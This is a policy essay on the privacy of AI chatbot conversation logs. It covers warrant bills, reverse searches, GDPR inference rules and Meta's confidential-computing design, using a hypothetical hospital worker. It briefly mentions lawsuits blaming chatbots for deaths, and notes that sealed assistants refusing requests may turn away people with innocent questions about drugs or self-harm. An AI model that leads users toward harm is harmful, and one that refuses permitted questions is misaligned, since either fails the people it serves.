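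The argument from chilling effects is strong. People often don't know whether a strike would be legal until they ask, so reporting the question would also deter workers who could legally strike. The domination argument is stronger, because the hospital is Samira's opponent in the dispute and could use her log to dismiss the organisers before they had spoken to anyone. Equality matters too, because Samira risks her right to stay in the country as well as the pay, and perhaps the job, that a colleague with citizenship would risk.

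Freedom of thought protects her only while she is deciding whether to strike. Once she asks the assistant to draft a message to her colleagues, she is organising. None of the arguments gives her a right to break the law. If the strike went ahead, they would not rule out a court order for the specific messages needed to prove who had called it.

The case is harder if the strikers plan to walk out of the emergency laboratory without notice, because patients could die waiting for blood tests. That would justify a warning, but not necessarily one with as much detail as the warning about the gunman. The police need to know who the gunman is to stop him, while the hospital needs only the date of the walkout to arrange cover for the laboratory.

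## Legal and technical limits on holding and using profiles

Laws can restrict who may use a conversation log. For example, they can let police read a gunman's messages but stop a hospital from reading another user's. Such rules can distinguish good reasons for access from bad ones, but they leave the log in place and restrain only people who obey them. A provider can also design its system so that it holds no readable log. This keeps out a secret police force, but it also keeps out detectives with a good reason to look.

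The main rules had reached different stages by early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Who could still use a log |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant for all stored content | US bill, introduced in June 2026 | Police with a warrant; employers |
| Limits on reverse prompt searches | Proposals; no federal law | Police who already have a name |
| Ban on government purchases | US bill, introduced in March 2026 | Private buyers and foreign governments |
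| Privilege for some AI conversations | Proposal | Anyone who doesn't need it as evidence in court |
| Purpose limits and protection for inferred sensitive data | EU law | National-security agencies |

### A warrant for all chat content

US law protects old messages less than new ones. A 1986 statute lets agencies open emails older than 180 days with a subpoena or court order instead of a search warrant, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Would Protect Archived Emails from Warrantless Searches* (2026). The Email Privacy Act would require a warrant for messages of any age. The bill would also let providers tell customers about a demand unless a court forbids it, according to the Office of Rep. Warren Davidson's *Davidson Introduces Bill to Require Warrants to Access Americans' Emails* (2026). A Republican and a Democrat in each chamber introduced it on 2 June. PolicySoup's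 *H.R. 9016 (119th) Bill Overview* lists it as before the House Judiciary Committee.

The bill covers stored communications, so it would protect prompts only if courts agree with Pfefferkorn that prompts count as stored communications. Congress could remove this uncertainty by naming prompts in the bill.

The bill would change little for ChatGPT users at first, because OpenAI already requires a warrant for content. But companies can change their policies, and xAI's policy mentions subpoenas.

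An earlier version passed the House by 419 votes to 0 in 2016 but did not pass the Senate. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, had objected that it would lose access to emails that a suspect refused to hand over, because it brings civil cases and can't obtain criminal warrants. That would be a real loss, though the agency can still demand messages from the suspect directly and ask a court to punish a refusal.

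### Limits on reverse searches

Requiring a warrant doesn't limit how many people one warrant can cover, and *Chatrie* didn't settle whether such a limit exists. The legal scholar Paul Ohm, whom Pfefferkorn discusses, argues that the 1986 statute probably doesn't authorise reverse searches at all. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service knew of no binding federal decision on reverse searches of chatbots. It noted that Congress has sometimes restricted searches more than the Constitution requires, as in the Privacy Protection Act, which limits some searches that affect free expression.

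In 2022 Google, Microsoft and Yahoo backed a New York bill to ban reverse searches by location or keyword, but it did not pass that year. Police and prosecutors oppose such bans because a reverse search may be their only lead when they have no suspect. A total ban on reverse prompt searches would have ruled out the Sherlock Holmes warrant, which was meant to identify a suspect in a child-abuse case.

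A cap on the number of accounts a warrant can cover would distinguish that warrant from a search for marchers. Suppose 500,000 people in Samira's city use the same assistant and 1% ask about the route of Saturday's march. A warrant for everyone who asked would expose 5,000 people to find someone who broke a few windows. If the provider first had to tell the judge how many accounts matched, without naming them, the judge could refuse. Police could get round a cap by adding criteria, such as living near the broken windows, until few accounts matched. The judge would therefore also have to ask whether the criteria point to a crime or only to an interest in the march.

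### A ban on buying data

An agency can easily avoid a warrant requirement if it can buy the same information. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. According to Just Security, it passed the House in 2024 with support from both parties, but the Senate never took it up. The Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026, which has not become law, revives the idea. It would ban federal purchases of commercial data on US residents and require a warrant for the FBI's searches of Americans' messages (Cameron, 2026, *US Lawmakers Move to Kill the FBI's Warrantless Wiretap Access*).

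The Biden administration opposed the 2024 bill, saying it would stop intelligence agencies and police from buying useful information that foreign adversaries and private companies could still buy. The fact that others could still buy the data is an argument for banning its sale as well. *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a proposal to do that for health and location data that people enter into AI systems. It would prevent anyone from buying a user's question about a pregnancy, but it wouldn't cover Samira's question about prayer times, which is neither health nor location data.

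A foreign government also can't imprison most Americans, so data it holds is usually less dangerous to them than the same data held by their own police. This weakens the Biden administration's comparison, though less so for exiles whose former government still pursues them.

### A privilege for some conversations

Sam Altman has argued since 2025 that conversations with an AI deserve the same protection as conversations with a therapist. His company, OpenAI, had an interest in such protection because it was then resisting demands for its users' chats in a copyright case. No US court or legislature has created a general privilege for AI conversations.

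The best legal precedent for a privilege covering chatbot conversations is *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), in which the Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy. The Court reasoned that patients wouldn't speak frankly without one, so refusing it would give courts little extra evidence. That reasoning fits chatbots poorly because users already confide in them, though it fits better where fear keeps people from speaking, as it did some of the women who avoided asking about abortion.

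If chatbot conversations were legally privileged, prosecutors and litigants would lose evidence that is available now. A narrow privilege would withhold less evidence. It could protect requests for medical or legal advice and, like attorney-client privilege, exclude any conversation that helps someone commit a crime. But someone would have to read the log to find the protected parts, because a question about depression may sit between a recipe and a tax form. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis recommends refining existing law for chatbots instead of replacing it.

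A privilege also governs only what a court may hear, so it doesn't stop an analyst from using a profile to compile a list of dissenters, or a manager from using one to decide whose contract to renew.

### European rules on purpose and inference

The GDPR restricts what companies in the European Union may do with a log. Under its principle of purpose limitation, a company that collects data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. To judge whether a new use is compatible, the company must consider how closely the purposes are linked, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the person and what safeguards exist. A provider might justify using Samira's visa question to improve a later answer to her, but not selling it to her employer. Regulators can fine a large company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

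The GDPR also bans processing data "revealing" religion, political opinions and other sensitive traits, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The EU's Court of Justice has read this to include inferences. In 2022 it held that publishing the name of an official's partner can reveal the official's sexual orientation. In 2024 it held that an order for medicine from an online pharmacy is health data even if the customer may be buying for someone else. By the same reasoning, Samira's question about prayer times is probably data about religion, even though she may only be planning shifts around her colleagues' prayers.

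The court went further in a 2023 case about Facebook. It ruled that if a company collects a set of data as a block and can't separate the items, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. The ban would then cover almost any long conversation log.

A rule this broad may achieve less than intended. If nearly every log is sensitive, providers will ask every user for explicit consent, and most users will click "agree" without reading. The court's adviser in the pharmacy case argued that such guesses were too uncertain to count as health data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new exception for sensitive data that remains in AI systems after a developer has tried to remove it. Privacy groups oppose the change, which they see as a concession to AI companies.

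These rules restrict companies, including employers, more than governments. National law can override purpose limitation to prevent crime, within limits. A separate directive lets police process sensitive data only where strictly necessary, and bans profiling that discriminates based on that data. National security remains the responsibility of each member state. An occupier like the one that took over the Dutch population register would ignore all of these rules, which is the main argument for not keeping a readable record.

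### Google's precedent

A company can end a kind of police search by changing where it stores its data, as Google did with location history. In December 2023, Google announced that it would store users' location history on their phones instead of its servers, and it completed the move in July 2025. By default, phones delete the history after three months, compared with 18 months on Google's servers. Users can back it up to Google, but the backup is encrypted so that Google can't read it.

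To answer a geofence warrant, Google had to search everyone's location records for phones near a crime. It could no longer do this once the records were stored on hundreds of millions of separate phones. Police can still examine a particular suspect's phone, but they must identify the suspect first. The change therefore protects people much better from mass searches than from targeted ones, which is roughly what many critics of reverse warrants wanted from the law.

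No US law obliged Google to keep the data in a searchable form. Pfefferkorn quotes the law student Jackie O'Neil, who wrote that without the power to require this, police are "at the mercy of large private companies". Pfefferkorn sees a lesson in this for lawyers at AI companies, many of whom used to work at Google.

The change came nine years after the first such warrant, and users lost the web version of their location history. Police can still seek location records from phone networks and other apps. Chats are harder to move from company servers to phones than location records are, because a phone can store and display a map by itself, but a prompt usually has to reach a model on a company's server.

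### How WhatsApp handles a prompt that Meta can't read

Confidential computing addresses this problem by processing data inside hardware designed so that the operator can't read it. On 13 May 2026 Meta launched Incognito Chat, a mode for talking to its assistant, Meta AI, in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* promises that nobody else can read these conversations, "not even Meta", and that they disappear by default. The company's technical paper, Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains how the underlying system handles a request:

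1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app without showing whose it is.
2. The phone contacts Meta through a relay that belongs to another company, Fastly. The relay knows the phone's IP address but can't read the request, and Meta receives the request without the address.
3. Meta's system picks a server without knowing who is asking. The server's processor computes a fingerprint of the software it is running and signs it with a key unique to that chip.
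4. The phone checks that the signature traces back to AMD, which makes the processor, and that the answer contains a random number the phone has just sent. It also checks that the fingerprint appears in a log kept by a third company, Cloudflare. If any check fails, it sends no prompt.
5. The phone and the protected part of the server agree on a temporary key. The phone encrypts the prompt, and only that part of the server can decrypt it.
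6. The model writes a reply, and the server encrypts it, sends it back and stores nothing. When the user asks another question, the phone sends the earlier conversation again.

The relay stops Meta from steering one person's requests to a compromised server, so an attacker would have to compromise the whole system to be sure of reaching Samira. For some features, the phone connects directly to the server once it has one, and Meta may then see the phone's IP address.

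A warrant for Samira's incognito chats would get no text from Meta's servers. Her phone supplies the conversation each time, and an assistant could remember its user in a similar way without the provider holding a profile. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) reported that ChatGPT's long-term memory required OpenAI to have access to users' data. A phone could instead store the memories and send the relevant ones with each prompt, though a user who lost the phone might lose them too.

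### What users still have to trust

Users rely on the fingerprint to know what the server is running. Before the first WhatsApp features launched, the security company Trail of Bits found 28 problems in the system, eight of them serious. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the server loaded some settings after the processor had taken the fingerprint. A malicious employee could have used those settings to run code that copied every message, and phones would still have accepted the server as genuine. Another flaw would have let someone who broke into one server reuse its proof of identity indefinitely on a fake one.

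Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems, partly fixed four, and chose to leave the other eight, which were all minor. Trail of Bits concluded that the approach can work but depends on getting hundreds of details right. Finding serious flaws before launch is partly reassuring, but an audit can't show that none remain.

Some weaknesses are in the hardware. NCC Group (2025), another security company that reviewed the system, noted that its guarantees depend mainly on AMD and NVIDIA technology with an "imperfect" record. The NVIDIA chips' memory and the links between the chips are not encrypted, so someone with physical access and specialised equipment might be able to read the data. Meta says that the speed of the links and the lack of suitable equipment on the market make this difficult, though these obstacles would deter an intelligence agency less than a thief.

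Outside researchers can inspect the programs in Meta's system, but not its models or their standing instructions. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that Apple and Google run similar systems, and that users of all these systems still have to trust the chip makers, the network operators and the abuse monitoring.

Data also leaves the protected server when the assistant searches the web. The model writes a search query of up to 100 characters, and Meta passes it unencrypted to a search engine, without the user's identity. Samira's question about the march would probably trigger such a search. Someone with access to the queries could learn that a WhatsApp user had asked about the route, but couldn't tell from the query alone that it was Samira. She can turn web search off, but then the assistant probably won't know the route.

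More information leaks when a sealed assistant uses connected tools. If it booked a doctor's appointment for Samira, the clinic and her email provider would each have a record of it. An officer who takes her phone while it is unlocked can also read whatever is still on the screen, and if it is a work phone, monitoring software may already have captured the conversation.

### When a government orders a different design

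A government that can't get a record may order a company to start making one. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after getting into the phone another way, so no appeals court decided whether the FBI could compel a company to weaken its own product. In early 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. In response, Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users.

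Meta's design would make a secret government order harder to carry out. Phones accept new server software only if it has an entry in Cloudflare's log, and researchers could notice the change. But Meta also writes the app that does this check, so a government could order an update that skips it, and most people install updates without examining them. In Russia, where many services must store messages and give them to the security agencies, a system that keeps nothing may be illegal.

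### Models on the user's own device

Running the model on a phone or laptop removes the need to trust a server. No provider receives the prompt, so a warrant served on the provider or a reverse search would yield nothing. Meta built its system for tasks too demanding to run on such devices.

The main obstacle to running a model on the user's own phone is memory. A model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up about 4 gigabytes if each is stored in 4 bits, which a recent phone can hold. A model with a trillion parameters would need 500 gigabytes. Small models can rewrite a paragraph or answer a common question about sick leave, but they make more mistakes than large ones on hard questions. Samira might get more privacy but worse advice about her visa.

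A local assistant may also save its chats on the device or in an online backup, which leaves them open to anyone who seizes the device or can read the backup. Google's location change has the same weakness, which matters most to people the police already suspect.

### Keeping records for less time

Short retention is the simplest design to adopt because the provider doesn't have to move the model. If someone uses an assistant at a steady rate, the size of their log is proportional to how long the provider keeps the text. Cutting Gemini's default retention from 18 months to 72 hours, the period it uses for temporary chats, would shrink the log about 180-fold.

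A provider that deletes prompts still reads them first, and a court can suspend the deletion, as one did in the copyright case against OpenAI. In November 2025 OpenAI said it was developing encryption that would keep ChatGPT messages private even from the company. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Announces Plans for "Client-Side Encryption" for ChatGPT* (2025) pointed out that this could mean encrypting only the stored history, after OpenAI's servers had processed the messages in readable form. That would protect old chats from a later warrant or leak, but an order to copy new messages as they arrived could still expose them.

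Business customers can get stronger terms than individuals. Some have "zero data retention", under which OpenAI keeps no prompts or replies after processing them. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that this never applied to ordinary ChatGPT plans. Anthropic says it required 30 days of retention for its strongest models, then announced a scheme that lets organisations keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Employees gain little from this scheme if their employer controls the storage.

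### Losing sight of dangerous users

A provider that can't read conversations can't report a user who plans to shoot his former manager. OpenAI noticed the Tumbler Ridge killer's account eight months before the attack, although it didn't tell the police. If OpenAI had been unable to read conversations, its employees would have had nothing to review.

Evidence of harm by the assistant may disappear too, because nobody can show what it said if neither the user nor Meta can recover the chat. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths they blame on chatbots. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told the BBC, in a report carried by MyJoyOnline, that he thinks people's questions to an AI should stay private, but that users then have to trust it not to lead them astray.

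Some dangers also become apparent only over time. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of someone who disguises an attack as a series of routine research questions. A system that treats each request separately may miss the pattern.

Defenders of sealed systems can argue that an assistant can refuse to help without reporting the user. A second model inside the protected server can check a prompt and block the reply, and Meta designed its system so that the company can't see the results of these checks. WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, said that Incognito Chat would start with text only and would refuse requests that could be read as harmful or illegal. Such refusals stop the assistant from helping the gunman but don't warn his manager. They may also turn away people with innocent questions about drugs or self-harm, who have some of the strongest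 reasons to want privacy.

Even if dangerous people prefer the sealed mode, any one user who chooses it is very unlikely to be dangerous. Suppose that 100 of a service's 800 million users are planning an attack, and that half of the attackers but only 5% of all users choose the sealed mode. The sealed mode would then have 50 attackers among 40 million users. That rate is 19 times higher than among everyone else but still only one in 800,000, so police who treated the choice as suspicious would be investigating people for wanting privacy.

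OpenAI is trying a compromise for business customers. Its automated systems look for patterns across conversations and send OpenAI only the category and severity of a suspected problem. Staff can't see the text unless the customer chooses to share it, for example to appeal. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing this with early customers in August. As an exception, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child abuse for review.

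A similar system for individual users could catch some attackers while exposing far less of everyone else's conversations. But it would still produce a list of flagged accounts. A government that could add "plans to protest" to the categories would get a list of dissenters without reading any chats, and would be less likely to find out that Samira only needed to drive across town. Publishing the categories and letting outsiders check them against the software would make such an addition harder to hide.

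The loss of evidence is easier to fix. An assistant could save an encrypted copy of each chat on the user's phone and let the user decide whether to keep it and whether to name a relative who could open it after their death. A family could then use the copy as evidence in a lawsuit over what a chatbot had said, without the company storing everyone's conversations. But anyone who seized the phone and forced its owner to unlock it could also read the copy.
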